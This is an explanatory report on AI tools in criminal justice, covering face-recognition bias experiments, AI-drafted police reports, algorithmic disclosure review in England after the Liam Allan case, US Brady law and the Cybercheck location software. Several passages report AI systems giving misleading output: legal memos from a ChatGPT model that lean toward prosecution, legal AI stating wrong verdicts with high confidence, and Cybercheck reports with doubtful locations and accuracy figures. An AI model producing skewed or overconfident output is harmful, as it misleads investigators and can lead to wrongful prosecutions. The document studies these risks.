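The volunteers were not police, most finished within 15 minutes, and nobody's freedom depended on their answers. Other experiments suggest that the effect is stronger under worse conditions. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the algorithm had more influence when masks hid part of the face. People also rely more on the software when they are rushed, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025).

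The software can also help. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), people who saw labels based on a real system's scores were more accurate than people working alone. In an ideal partnership, the person would correct the software's mistakes and accept its help with their own. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) describes the results of the few studies of such partnerships as far from ideal.

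### Random scores and random criminal records

Face search software often shows a score beside each candidate, and sometimes facts about the person. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, assigned scores and facts at random to test whether they changed people's judgement. In each of two tasks, 149 American adults recruited online compared a surveillance picture from a real investigation with three candidates, all presumably innocent. They rated from 1 to 7 how closely each candidate resembled the person in the picture, then picked one as the culprit or answered "none of them".

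In one task, the candidates had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, one candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the Coast Guard.

| Information beside the face | Average resemblance | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
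| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

A higher score made a face look more like the culprit's to participants but did not make them more likely to pick it. A criminal record had a smaller effect on perceived resemblance but roughly doubled a face's chance of being picked. In the score task, 74% of participants picked an innocent man, as did 57% in the criminal record task.

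About 22 people picked the man who was in prison at the time, which suggests that many participants were not reading closely. Only 14% made fewer than two errors on an attention check. The researchers kept everyone in the analysis and argue that inattention would weaken the effects. Inattention also makes these participants a poor guide to how detectives would act on a real case.

The comparison between scores and criminal records is also uncertain. All the faces in the score task were white, and all those in the criminal-record task were Black. Most participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to compare. All three scores were also high, and a score of 30 might have discouraged people from choosing a candidate in a way that 84 did not.

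### Dutch officers and advice they already agreed with

*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports one of the few experiments on serving police. The researchers gave 124 Dutch officers up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and received 294 responses. In each, the officer had to choose one of two places to intercept the fleeing suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one of them.

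The researchers had interviewed officers to learn which place their colleagues would probably choose. In the robbery, that was the place near the motorway, because robbers of this kind usually escape in fast cars. The system randomly recommended either this place or the less intuitive one, and gave a short reason about half the time. Officers then rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7.

| Advice | No explanation | Explanation |
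|---|---|---|
| Against the usual police view | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with it | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Selten and colleagues found that officers trusted AI advice significantly more when it matched the usual police view, and those who trusted it more were more likely to follow it. Explanations of the advice made no significant difference. They conclude that officers are more prone to confirmation bias than to automation bias, and do not blindly trust AI.

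Officers rated even the unwelcome advice above the midpoint of the scale, so they did not dismiss it. The original plan included a group that received no advice, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because it did not test their hypotheses. That group could have shown where officers go without advice, and so how many of them changed their choice because of the software. The officers also had no experience of the system, and the researchers note that automation bias mostly occurs in fields where people have long used reliable machines.

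### Deference and confirmation bias

Automation bias and confirmation bias can lead to the same wrongful arrest for different reasons. An officer with automation bias gives up a correct view because a machine's output contradicts it, while one with confirmation bias accepts whatever supports an existing view, from a machine or anyone else, and discounts the rest.

Confirmation bias affects forensic examiners even when no computer is involved. Dror gave five fingerprint experts prints they had matched in their own old cases, along with new, misleading information about the case. Most of them changed their minds, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*. In a later test cited by Stewart and Kukucka, examiners reversed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

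Suppose a detective working alone judges 80 of 100 face pairs correctly, the software judges 90 correctly, and their mistakes are independent.

| Detective's own view | Software | Pairs | Detective who always defers | Detective who never changes their mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | Right | Right |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | Wrong | Right |
| Wrong | Right | 18 | Right | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Wrong | Wrong |
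| Total right | | | 90 | 80 |

Always deferring is the better policy here, which is a fair argument for trusting good software. But the human check then adds nothing, because all ten of the software's mistakes get through. A detective who always picked the correct judgment when the two disagreed would get 98 right. Howard and colleagues point out that people and algorithms may misjudge the same faces. In that case, both would be wrong on more pairs, and even this ideal detective would do worse.

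Police can protect a detective's own view, for example by having the detective write it down before the software's answer appears. This would help with the eight pairs that a deferring detective gets wrong, but not with the 18 that a stubborn detective gets wrong, and it may make the stubborn detective more attached to the mistake. For those 18, police need a reviewer who doesn't know the detective's theory, or a deliberate search for evidence against it.

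Case-file assistants can combine the two biases if a detective treats an answer shaped by the detective's own theory as independent support for it.

### Language models and planted errors

In the experiment closest to police report-writing (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report of it, which was either accurate or contained planted misinformation, and then took memory tests and gave their impressions of the incident. The misinformation impaired their memory of the incident and changed their impressions, especially among people who identified strongly with the police.

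Some participants also looked for errors in the report or watched body-camera footage. *Reducing the Impact of AI-Generated Misinformation on Memory and Perception* calls these safeguards "largely effective", while the researchers' conference poster calls the protection "partial". Either description supports checking a draft against the video. However, the participants had only read about the incident, and an officer who was there might remember it better and resist the errors more.

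Prosecutors who use AI may receive advice that favours prosecution. For *Hiding in Plain Sight*, researchers had a ChatGPT model write over 140,000 legal memos from real police reports of common low-level offences. They expected racial bias but found a more basic tendency to favour prosecution. They tested the model rather than prosecutors, so the size of the effect on charging decisions is unknown. But such a memo would push a prosecutor towards charging if they deferred to it or already wanted to charge.

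Users also cannot rely on a model's stated confidence to tell them when it may be wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested AI systems on Indian law and found a pronounced pattern of wrong verdicts given with a confidence of at least nine out of ten.

These experiments concern visible errors, not omissions. No published experiment seems to have measured how many planted omissions detectives or prosecutors notice when they use a language model on a case file. This is a serious gap because omissions are hard to catch.

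### Evidence for the remedies

Few of the proposed remedies have been tried on people who do the job.

| Remedy | Police or forensic examiners | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the output | None known | Less harm from wrong advice |
| Hiding scores | Indirect: altered scores had no clear effect on misses | Indirect: scores changed ratings but not identifications |
| Shuffling lists | More misses in one experiment, no clear change in another | None known |
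| Independent second review | Indirect support | Indirect support |
| Explanations | No clear benefit | No clear benefit |
| Training | Weaker bias among certified examiners | None known |
| Required sign-off | No direct test known | No direct test known |
| Looking for errors or watching the video | None known | Partial protection |

Of the ways to reduce deference to machines, having people form their own view first has the best experimental support. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain, recruited online, to judge the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases. In each case, seven witness statements pointed towards the same verdict, and an AI system gave the wrong assessment. People who saw the assessment before judging were less accurate than people who judged first.

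Agudo and colleagues also describe an American experiment on predicting whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested. The software's advice was only sometimes wrong, and participants who made a forecast, saw the software's and then made another were the most accurate. In another study, few participants changed their forecast after seeing the estimate of a program they knew to be 68% accurate. Judging first may therefore also lead people to ignore good advice.

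A detective can't review ten million faces, but can write down the visible features of the man in the still before opening the candidate list. A scar or hairline noted in advance is harder to explain away later.

Hiding scores from examiners may achieve less than its supporters hope. When Dror and Wertheim artificially spread the scores on fingerprint lists, the share of true matches that examiners missed did not change significantly. Hiding a candidate's criminal record looks more useful, since the record had a much larger effect on identifications in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment.

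Shuffling the lists could do harm. In one of Dror and Wertheim's experiments, examiners missed more true matches when the order was random, and in another, random order made no clear difference. But the examiners did not know the lists were shuffled, and the lists still showed scores, attached to the wrong prints. An openly shuffled list without scores might work better. Dror and Wertheim warn that the computer's ranking contains useful information, and that researchers should find out whether it helps more than it misleads before laboratories remove it.

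A second reviewer helps most if they don't know the first reviewer's answer. *Cognitive and contextual influences in determination of latent fingerprint suitability* reports that fingerprint examiners were more likely to call a mark unsuitable for comparison if they knew a colleague had done so, but knowing that a colleague had called it suitable had no such effect. Howard and colleagues' finding that human and computer verdicts are equally persuasive also supports withholding the first answer from the second reviewer.

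Researchers have tested explanations of AI advice on police, but the evidence that they help is weak. Besides the Dutch experiment, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, visual and combined explanations of a crime prediction system on retired police officers and members of the public. Combined explanations made the retired officers trust the system more but didn't improve their decisions. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) describe the goal as neither stubbornly rejecting advice nor complacently accepting it, and an explanation that only raises trust doesn't achieve that.

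Training may help, since a colleague's opinion had less influence on certified fingerprint examiners. But certification wasn't random, and more careful people may be more likely to seek it. Stewart and Kukucka cite research finding that training improves face comparison only slightly and inconsistently, and an experiment in which misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. A 2023 US government audit found that only 5% of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed training.

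Police software relies on human sign-off more than any other safeguard, but there is little evidence that it works. Officials in Catalonia must confirm or change the risk scores that the RisCanvi program gives to prisoners, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Only 18% of the prisoners it classed as high risk went on to reoffend, according to Agudo and colleagues. The low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that officials defer to the program, because many of its other scores may have been right. There is more direct evidence from police supervisors, who rated Draft One reports as less accurate than ordinary ones but approved both kinds equally often.

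## AI in the search for material owed to the defence in England

Omissions do the most damage when police are looking for evidence that would help the accused. Prosecutors in England and Wales must disclose unused material that might help the defence, but they can disclose only what somebody has found. In 2017 the prosecution of Liam Allan, a 22-year-old student, collapsed because a detective had missed messages that the police had held for at least 21 months. The detective was not using AI, but a badly run AI search could miss evidence in the same way.

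### The messages in the Allan case

In January 2016 a woman told London's Metropolitan Police that Allan had raped and sexually assaulted her several times. He said their relationship had been consensual. Prosecutors charged him with 12 offences, for which he could have spent more than ten years in prison, according to ITV News' *'Urgent' police review after rape trial collapses* (2017).

The detective sent the woman's phone to a police laboratory, which recovered more than 57,000 lines of messages. He searched them, kept no note of his method, and recorded in February 2016 that he had found nothing relevant. The Metropolitan Police and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) later described how others relied on that conclusion in *A joint review of the disclosure process* (2018). An inspector sent the case to prosecutors without knowing what was on the phone. The prosecutor who authorised the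 charges did not ask about it. When Allan's lawyers requested the woman's texts and social media messages, the detective replied that a wider check was not "proportionate or necessary". In November 2017 a prosecution barrister asked whether anyone had looked at the full download, and accepted the detective's assurance that it contained nothing relevant.

The trial began on 27 November. The next day, a newly appointed prosecution barrister gave the defence a copy of the download. Allan's barrister read it overnight and found texts between the woman and her friends that undermined the accusation. The judge discharged the jury, and prosecutors dropped the case on 14 December.

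The joint review found no evidence that anyone had deliberately hidden the messages, and blamed "a combination of error, lack of challenge, and lack of knowledge". The detective wrote, "I had wrongly assured myself that I had looked through this entire download." Police and prosecutors apologised to Allan, who had spent almost two years on bail, according to HuffPost UK's *Police Apologise To Student Liam Allan After Review Of Collapsed Rape Trial*.

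Allan's barrister found within two days what the detective had missed, probably because the barrister knew what the defence was and had a strong reason to keep reading.

### The steps of disclosure

English disclosure has five main steps, and things went wrong in Allan's case at every one after the first.

| Step | What should happen | What happened in Allan's case |
|---|---|---|
| Retain | Investigators record and keep anything that may bear on the case | Police kept the phone download |
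| Schedule | The disclosure officer lists the relevant unused material | The list had three items and left out the download |
| Reveal | The officer points out to the prosecutor anything that may meet the disclosure test | The detective pointed out nothing |
| Apply the test | The prosecutor discloses whatever might weaken the case or help the defence | The prosecutor never looked at the download |
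| Keep under review | Police and prosecutors look again as the issues change | The detective declined to search more widely |

The schedule matters because the defence does not normally see unused material unless the prosecutor decides to disclose it. Prosecutors send the defence a list of the non-sensitive items and withhold a separate list of sensitive ones. The accused then sets out their case in a defence statement and can ask a judge under section 8 of the 1996 Act to order further disclosure. But it is hard for a lawyer to ask for an item without knowing it exists.

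The Attorney General's guidelines on disclosure already allowed police to search large volumes of material by sampling, keywords or other tools instead of reading all of it, as long as they recorded the method and told the prosecution and defence. If the detective had recorded how he searched the 57,000 lines, a prosecutor could have seen how narrow the search was and asked for a better one.

### How technology-assisted review decides what nobody reads

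Lawyers use the term technology-assisted review, or predictive coding, for the ranking method that learns from an officer's decisions. Reviewers read down the ranked list to a cut-off, and nobody reads the items below it except any checked in an audit.

A simple version gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and a starting value, and converts the total, t, into a score between 0 and 1:

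score = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The software chooses weights that make the scores fit the reviewers' labels as closely as possible. Suppose an officer trains a model on the invented case of Reed, who is suspected of breaking into a warehouse but was at a hospital at the time. The starting value is −4, "warehouse" has a weight of 3 and "tonight" has a weight of 1.5, so a message containing both words gets a total of 0.5 and a score of 0.62. If no message that the officer labelled relevant mentioned a hospital, "hospital" may have a weight of about zero. Reed's message to his sister, which contains his alibi, would then score about 0.02, and with a cut-off of 0.3 nobody would read it. Newer models compare meanings instead of single words, but they also learn what is relevant from the examples they receive.

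In the older form of the method, reviewers train the model once and then use it to rank every document. In continuous active learning, the model keeps learning as they read, which is more efficient and can correct early mistakes. Reviewers usually stop when a long run of documents contains almost nothing relevant. But they may only have run out of messages similar to those already found, and a group of relevant messages on a different subject could remain near the bottom of the ranking.

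Civil litigants have used trained models to review documents for over a decade, often after agreeing on how to use them. Criminal investigations are harder because police search first for evidence of guilt and must then disclose evidence that helps the accused. A model trained for the first task may perform badly at the second. Officers should therefore label examples of material that would help the accused, and retrain the model when the defence statement arrives.

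### Auditing the unread messages

Police can estimate how much relevant material a search has missed by reading a random sample of what the tool did not flag. Suppose a phone and its backups contain a million messages. The tool flags 50,000, and reviewers find 4,000 relevant messages among them. They then read a random 1,500 of the other 950,000 and find three more relevant ones.

estimated number missed = (3 / 1,500) × 950,000 = 1,900

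estimated recall = 4,000 / (4,000 + 1,900) = 68%

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only three messages. The 95% confidence interval for the number of messages the tool missed is about 390 to 5,540, which gives a recall of about 42% to 91%.

| Messages sampled | Relevant ones found | Estimated recall | 95% interval | Reading time at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0 | 100% | 63% to 100% | 4 hours |
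| 1,500 | 3 | 68% | 42% to 91% | 4 hours |
| 15,000 | 30 | 68% | 60% to 76% | 42 hours |

Even if a sample contained no relevant messages, the tool could still have missed more than 2,000. A sample ten times larger narrows the range considerably, and 42 hours of work is reasonable in a serious case.

Recall gives every relevant message equal weight, but one message can decide a case. The 1,500-message sample has about a one in 630 chance of including any particular unread message. Even a tool with 99% recall would fail Reed if it missed the hospital message. The audit also relies on the reader to recognise what matters. If the detective in Allan's case had audited his own search, he might have read one of the crucial texts and marked it irrelevant. A second person who has read the defence statement should do the audit.

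An officer reading a million messages at ten seconds each would need about 2,800 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work, and would also make mistakes. Reading the 50,000 messages the model flagged takes about 140 hours. Police could use much of the time saved for searches that don't depend on the model, such as reading every message the accused and the complainant sent around the time of the alleged offence.

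### Fisher's alternative to handing everything over

Fisher published his review in March 2025 with 45 recommendations. He considered a system, known as "the keys to the warehouse", in which the defence receives everything the prosecution holds. Allan's case seems to support the idea, since the defence found the messages as soon as it had the download.

Fisher rejected a general rule of giving the defence all the material. He argued that small legal aid firms could not search millions of documents, so their clients might be worse off than under the present system. Police would still have to examine everything first to remove private, sensitive and legally privileged information, so they would save little time. He also thought that English courts lacked the strong protective orders that American judges use to control what lawyers do with such material. These are good arguments against handing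 over a fraud investigation's entire database, but much weaker ones against letting a lawyer search one phone under supervision.

Fisher wanted to keep the 1996 Act and let police and prosecutors use technology within it. He argued that software could reduce both the workload and the effect of an officer's bias, though he accepted that improper use could cause important material to be missed. He cited the Post Office scandal, in which prosecutors relied on faulty accounting software to convict innocent people, as a reason for openness about how police configure and test their tools. He also wanted the defence to have "the fullest possible access to technology".

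### What the government accepted

In its *Update on the Government Response to Part One of the Independent Review* (2026), the Home Office promised a reply by 20 May 2026. The reply came on 14 July and also covered the disclosure proposals of Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge who had reviewed the criminal courts.

| Proposal | Government's decision |
|---|---|
| Let software help find disclosable material, with no duty to examine every item by hand | Accepted; will amend the code of practice |
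| Use AI to write summaries for schedules | Pilot first, then expand in phases |
| List some items by metadata alone | Accepted; will amend the code |
| Write a cross-agency protocol on AI | Accepted |
| Have an officer certify the technology in each case | Refused |
| Let the defence propose search terms and receive the results | Accepted in principle; details undecided |
| Create an intensive court process for the largest cases | Will explore a pilot |

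The government's main argument for using AI to find this material is that the volume of digital material would otherwise overwhelm investigators and delay trials. It also argues that defendants would receive relevant material sooner. In its announcement, the Home Office cited an estimate that officers spent about 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on disclosure and case files for cases in which prosecutors later took no further action.

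The change to the code is less radical than the announcement suggested, because the guidelines and the courts had already accepted that police need not read everything. But it would apply at all three stages where a person might otherwise have noticed a missing item: when police identify relevant material, when they select what may meet the disclosure test, and when the prosecutor reviews a large volume of it. The Home Office calls technology an aid to professional judgement, not a substitute for it. That is true of the items a person sees, but nobody assesses the messages that the software leaves out.

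The protocol is supposed to set standards for human oversight, testing and record-keeping, building on a joint procedure that police chiefs and the CPS have developed. The government promised to involve defence lawyers and judges in writing it. The government also plans a forum on disclosure technology with two groups, one for law enforcement and other operational bodies and one that includes the defence and the judiciary. The operational group will consider how to configure the tools and assess their performance, so defence lawyers may have less influence over the settings than over the principles.

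### Summaries and metadata in schedules

The national PoliceAI centre plans to pilot tools that summarise digital material, and aims to extend them to all forces in 2027. The government has given the centre £75 million and expects it to free six million hours of police time a year by 2028. That forecast covers all of PoliceAI's work and does not include an estimate of how many disclosable items the software will miss.

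A summary can be accurate and still omit what the defence needs. In Reed's case, an AI might describe a month of his texts to his sister as "family matters, including their mother's health", which would give his lawyer little reason to ask for them. The code requires officers who list items as a group to describe separately anything that might meet the disclosure test, but officers can do this only if they have found the relevant item. A useful pilot would plant messages that might meet the test in sample files and count how often the summaries mention them.

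A metadata schedule gives details such as the date, sender and recipient of each message without describing its content. Software can extract these details without a language model, which removes the risk of hallucination. Reed's lawyer would see that Reed texted his sister at 11.31 p.m., nine minutes before the neighbour saw a man outside the warehouse, and could ask for that text. Fisher intended these schedules mainly for less relevant items, but they may be most useful for finding items that police wrongly thought irrelevant. For a phone holding a lot of data, the schedule could run to a million rows, so the defence would need a searchable copy.

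The government also supports postponing the full schedule in more serious cases where the suspect is likely to plead guilty, if the prosecutor agrees. Fisher put the guilty plea rate at 65% at the end of 2023, so this could save a great deal of work. But some people may plead guilty before anyone has listed the unused material, and any evidence that would have helped them may never be found.

### Certification and the defence's right to propose searches

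Fisher recommended that an officer certify, in each case, the steps taken to configure the technology correctly and operate it competently. This certificate would have been part of the disclosure management document, in which the prosecution explains its approach to the court and the defence. Police and other operational bodies objected to personal certification, and the government decided that assurance should come from organisation-wide processes instead.

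An officer can't vouch for how a commercial AI model works internally, so testing it centrally makes some sense. But a national test can't show whether the officer in a particular case chose good examples, set a sensible cut-off or loaded all the data. The Serious Fraud Office's Axcelerate problem came from how staff had configured the software. The government did accept in principle that disclosure management documents should contain more information, possibly including the technology used and how the prosecution checked it. If the final rules required the settings and the audit result for each case, the loss of the certificate would matter much less.

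The defence's right to search is also unsettled. Leveson proposed that defence lawyers could suggest search terms, subject to a judge's decision, and that the prosecution should disclose the results. Lawyers can already suggest terms under the Attorney General's guidelines, but Allan's experience shows how easily an officer can dismiss a request. Police and prosecutors broadly supported the proposal but worried about delay and cost. The government asked the committee that writes criminal procedure rules and the Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary, to consider how the proposal should work, including with AI tools.

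In *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* (2026), the law firm Peters & Peters argues that these two decisions leave defence lawyers unsure what they can ask for if they suspect that an AI tool missed something. The firm welcomes the defence's place in the new forum but points out that the forum does not provide technical expertise. Large clients may be able to pay for an expert to test the prosecution's tool, while people on legal aid often can't. The firm also warns that the wording of a prompt can change a language model's answers, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to apply one legal test consistently.

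The firm suggests, among other remedies, that both sides agree on a single expert to explain the tool to the court and assess whether the prosecution used it properly. This would cost too much to do in every burglary case, but seems proportionate in a large fraud. The expert could be used within Fisher's intensive process for the largest cases, which would require the prosecution to disclose exactly how it configured its technology and the defence to respond. A judge would resolve disputes at a special hearing, and could also decide whether the defence may use the prosecution's tools.

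The civil liberties group Liberty goes further in *Demand Limits on Police AI*, calling for independent testing before police use any AI system, a named person accountable for each AI-assisted decision, and a record that lets others trace how the police reached the decision. The refusal to require personal certification conflicts with Liberty's call for a named accountable person.

### Developments since July

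No results from the PoliceAI disclosure pilots seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The government that announced the reforms has since left office, so the reforms are less certain to go ahead on the original timetable.

Police leaders have since become more cautious about generative AI. Thorne (2026) explains in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that forces in England and Wales were told in October to pause some uses in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. The pause does not necessarily affect software that ranks documents. It is still awkward for a plan to have AI summarise evidence in every force next year, because courts and defence lawyers rely on schedules as well as court statements.

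Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* reported in July 2026 that police were working with the American data company Palantir on tools that would let investigators use AI to analyse the contents of phones. Defence lawyers have also been using AI on disclosed material, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *United Kingdom*.

### Whether the prosecutor "knows" what the software missed

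American courts judge the prosecution mainly by what it failed to hand over. Under *Brady*, good faith is no excuse. In *Strickler v. Greene* (1999), the Supreme Court said the state can commit a violation by suppressing evidence either "willfully or inadvertently". A prosecutor therefore can't defeat a *Brady* claim just by saying they honestly relied on software.

It is harder to say whether the prosecution suppresses a message that nobody on its side has read. Under *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the *Brady* duty covers what the police know, so if a detective reads Reed's hospital message and forgets about it, the prosecutor is responsible. The same should be true if an AI assistant describes the message in an answer that the detective receives but doesn't finish reading. The prosecutor's responsibility is less clear if the tool indexed the message and ranked it 3,112th.

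One argument is that the government should bear the risk of a poor search because the police hold the phone, choose the tool and write the question, and that investigators would otherwise have a reason to search narrowly. The opposing argument is that *Kyles* concerns what people know, and that storing a message is different from knowing what it says. If possession were enough, prosecutors would be responsible for every favourable sentence on every seized drive, however carefully they had searched.

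The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar question in *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), a banking case in which investigators used search software on a huge collection of data. It reasoned that the prosecution gained no advantage over the defence from material that prosecutors had not examined either, so failing to disclose that material was not withholding in the usual sense. But the court also considered a defence say in how investigators decide what is relevant to be an important safeguard. It found no breach on this point, partly because the defendants had not pursued the available ways of asking for more. The reasoning supports Leveson's proposal, but it fits AI search tools poorly, because a prosecutor who can query the whole collection at any time has an advantage over a defendant who can't.

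American prosecutors often avoid the problem by giving the defence a copy of the data. In *United States v. Skilling* (2009), which arose from the collapse of Enron, a federal appeals court found no suppression although the government's open file ran to several hundred million pages. The file was searchable, and the government had also supplied indexes and a set of important documents. Other judges have required more. In *United States v. Saffarinia* (2020), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ordered prosecutors to identify any *Brady* material they knew of within a production of millions of pages. Reed's lawyer could search a copy of the phone for the alibi, but would still need the time and software to find it.

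English law depends less on what the prosecutor knew. The police have their own duty to pursue reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from the suspect, which plainly include checking where Reed was at the time of the burglary. If the message came to light after a conviction, the Court of Appeal would consider whether it made the conviction unsafe, even if the prosecutor had acted properly.

### Prompts, outputs and logs

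A record of the search can settle some of these arguments by showing whether the tool retrieved the hospital message, whether an officer opened it, and whether anyone asked where Reed was. Neither country's courts have clearly decided when the defence is entitled to such records.

English law provides a good basis for disclosing the prompts. The guidelines already expect police to record their search words and tell the defence about them, and a question typed to an AI assistant serves the same purpose as a search word. The assistant's output may itself have to be disclosed. If an assistant concluded that Reed was probably at the hospital, that answer could reasonably help the defence and lead it to the message.

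American prosecutors have a stronger argument for refusing to disclose their prompts and the summaries they receive. Federal Rule 16 generally protects internal documents that government lawyers and agents make while investigating or prosecuting a case, which could cover both. *Brady* overrides that protection for favourable evidence that is material, but a prosecutor might satisfy it by handing over the hospital message without the conversation in which the assistant mentioned it.

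The conversation could still matter to the defence. In *Kyles*, the US Supreme Court recognised that a defendant can use withheld evidence to attack the quality of the police investigation. A log showing that detectives asked 40 questions about Reed's guilt and none about his whereabouts would support such an attack. Similarly, the New Jersey court in *State v. Arteaga* ordered disclosure about a face search because the details were relevant to the reliability of the identification. A defendant would have a weaker claim to the logs if detectives used the assistant only to find a recording that the jury then heard.

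Prosecutors could reasonably object that a complete log would reveal their strategy. A judge could read the log privately, or order disclosure of only the prompts, the software version, the cut-off and the audit result. Neither is possible if the police delete the log. California's duty to keep AI first drafts applies to police reports, so it would not necessarily preserve the questions a detective asked about a phone.

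### Letting the defence search in the Netherlands

In the Netherlands, defence lawyers can sometimes check the evidence more directly. The Netherlands Forensic Institute, a government laboratory, developed Hansken, a platform that extracts and indexes data from seized devices so that investigators can search it. In some cases, including prosecutions based on large collections of messages from encrypted phones, defence lawyers have been able to search data in Hansken themselves, sometimes at the institute with its staff's help. They may need permission from the prosecutor or a judge, and they generally get only the data connected with their client's case, not the whole collection, which contains other people's messages.

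This arrangement avoids some of Fisher's objections to handing over the warehouse. The data can stay on a government system, and the defence doesn't have to buy its own software. A lawyer can also try several searches without having to persuade the police that each one is proportionate. But someone still has to decide what private material the lawyer may see, and a legal aid lawyer still needs paid time to look. Both sides also rely on the same platform, so if it can't read the messages in a particular app, neither will find them there.

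Fisher recommended that English defence firms receive licensed access to the tools that investigators buy, mainly so that the prosecution can transfer schedules and disclosable material easily. A licence alone would not have helped Allan, because his lawyers needed access to the download.

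## Cybercheck and the courts that asked how it worked

Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sold Cybercheck to American police as a way to show that a suspect's devices had been near a crime scene, sometimes years earlier. The software kept almost nothing beyond its conclusions, so the defence had no search log to examine. Prosecutors in Akron, Ohio, presented its findings to juries in two murder trials, and both ended in convictions.

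### What Global Intelligence sold

An investigator entered basic details of a case in an online portal. Cybercheck then assembled a "cyber profile" of the suspect from identifiers such as email addresses, phone numbers and social media accounts, and looked for wireless networks that a device with that profile had tried to join. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that more than 700 algorithms did this without human help, according to WIRED's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024). He said they used only open-source data, meaning information anyone can find without a warrant.

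Mosher told jurors that phone apps constantly try to connect to wireless networks. Each network has a physical location, so an attempted connection shows where the phone was, to within about 25 metres. The reports gave an accuracy figure, such as 93.13% or 97.25%.

A Cybercheck search could cost as little as $309. Akron agreed to pay $25,000 for 50 cases and 40 hours of "real time intelligence", according to an NBC News story that the AI Incident Database reprints. By 2023, nearly 300 agencies in 40 states had used Cybercheck in nearly 8,000 cases, according to prosecutors in New York. Mosher had given larger numbers under oath in November 2022, citing 345 agencies and about 24,000 searches.

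### Why experts doubted the locations

When a phone tries to join a wireless network, it exchanges radio signals with a router. The phone, the router, or someone capturing signals nearby may keep a record, but these records are not normally published. Public maps of wireless networks list the routers, not the phones that passed them.

Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation where Mosher had taken more than a dozen courses, and his team reviewed Cybercheck reports and testimony at WIRED's request. Lee said an analyst would need to intercept the signal or get access to the device or the network's logs, which requires a search warrant. When WIRED asked the company how it knew about connections made years earlier, an unnamed employee replied that there was "no specific single source of information".

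### What defence lawyers found

The most damaging discovery about Cybercheck came from a mistyped date. In August 2020 gunmen in Akron shot two adults and killed a 20-month-old boy. Police suspected Phillip Mendoza, but Sprint and Google location data obtained by warrant did not place him or his devices at the scene. In 2022 a Cybercheck report placed him there with a stated accuracy of 93.13%. Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, noticed that the report was for 20 August, but the shooting had happened on 2 August. The company later produced a second report with the right date and everything else unchanged, including the time of day, the networks and the accuracy figure.

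The company stands by both reports and says it is "not uncommon" to find the same device at a location on another date. Mendoza could have visited the street twice, but it is much easier to believe that the program ignored the date than that both visits happened at the same time of day and received the same score to two decimal places.

Malarcik also represented one of two men accused of a fatal robbery. Their lawyers' experts could not find the social media accounts that the Cybercheck report cited, and the report attributed one email address to both men. Mosher had testified that its conclusions were 98.2% accurate.

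He had also testified in two Akron cases that nobody had peer-reviewed the software. In a third, in October 2023, he said the University of Saskatchewan had reviewed it. A judge ordered him to produce the study, and he sent a 47-page document that looked like instructions for the software and named no reviewer. The university told NBC that it had a research contract with the company but had no part in the document, and that nobody had peer-reviewed the research.

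Mosher's account of his experience as a witness also proved inaccurate. He told a Colorado judge that he had testified in two Canadian cases about child abuse images. A defence investigator contacted the Canadian authorities and learned that in one case the defendant had pleaded guilty on the first day and Mosher never testified. In the other, the man he named was never charged. Global Intelligence replied that Mosher had felt he should report all his involvement with courts, including statements to investigators, and that other prosecutors had attributed the matter to a misunderstanding.

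### Where the cases stand

| Defendant | What happened to the report | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Salah Mahdi, Akron | Jury heard it | Appeal court upheld the conviction, December 2023 |
| Adarus Black, Akron | Jury heard it | Appeal court upheld the conviction, March 2024 |
| Javion Rankin, Akron | Judge excluded it, June 2023 | Appeal court reversed the exclusion, September 2024 |
| Demonte and Demetrius Carr, Akron | Judge excluded it, autumn 2023 | Appeal court reversed the exclusion, September 2024 |
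| Phillip Mendoza, Akron | Prosecutors withdrew it | Pleaded guilty, August 2024 |
| Sergio Cerna, Texas | Prosecutors withdrew it during a hearing | Jury convicted him, March 2024 |
| Unnamed man, Colorado | Prosecutors planned to use it | Prosecutors dropped the charges, August 2023 |
| Unnamed defendant, New York | Judge excluded it, 2023 | No later ruling known |

No court appears to have reopened either conviction in which jurors heard the evidence. In 2024 the sheriff's office in Summit County, which includes Akron, confirmed that it was investigating whether Mosher had lied under oath. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged him by early December 2026, and the allegation remains unproved.

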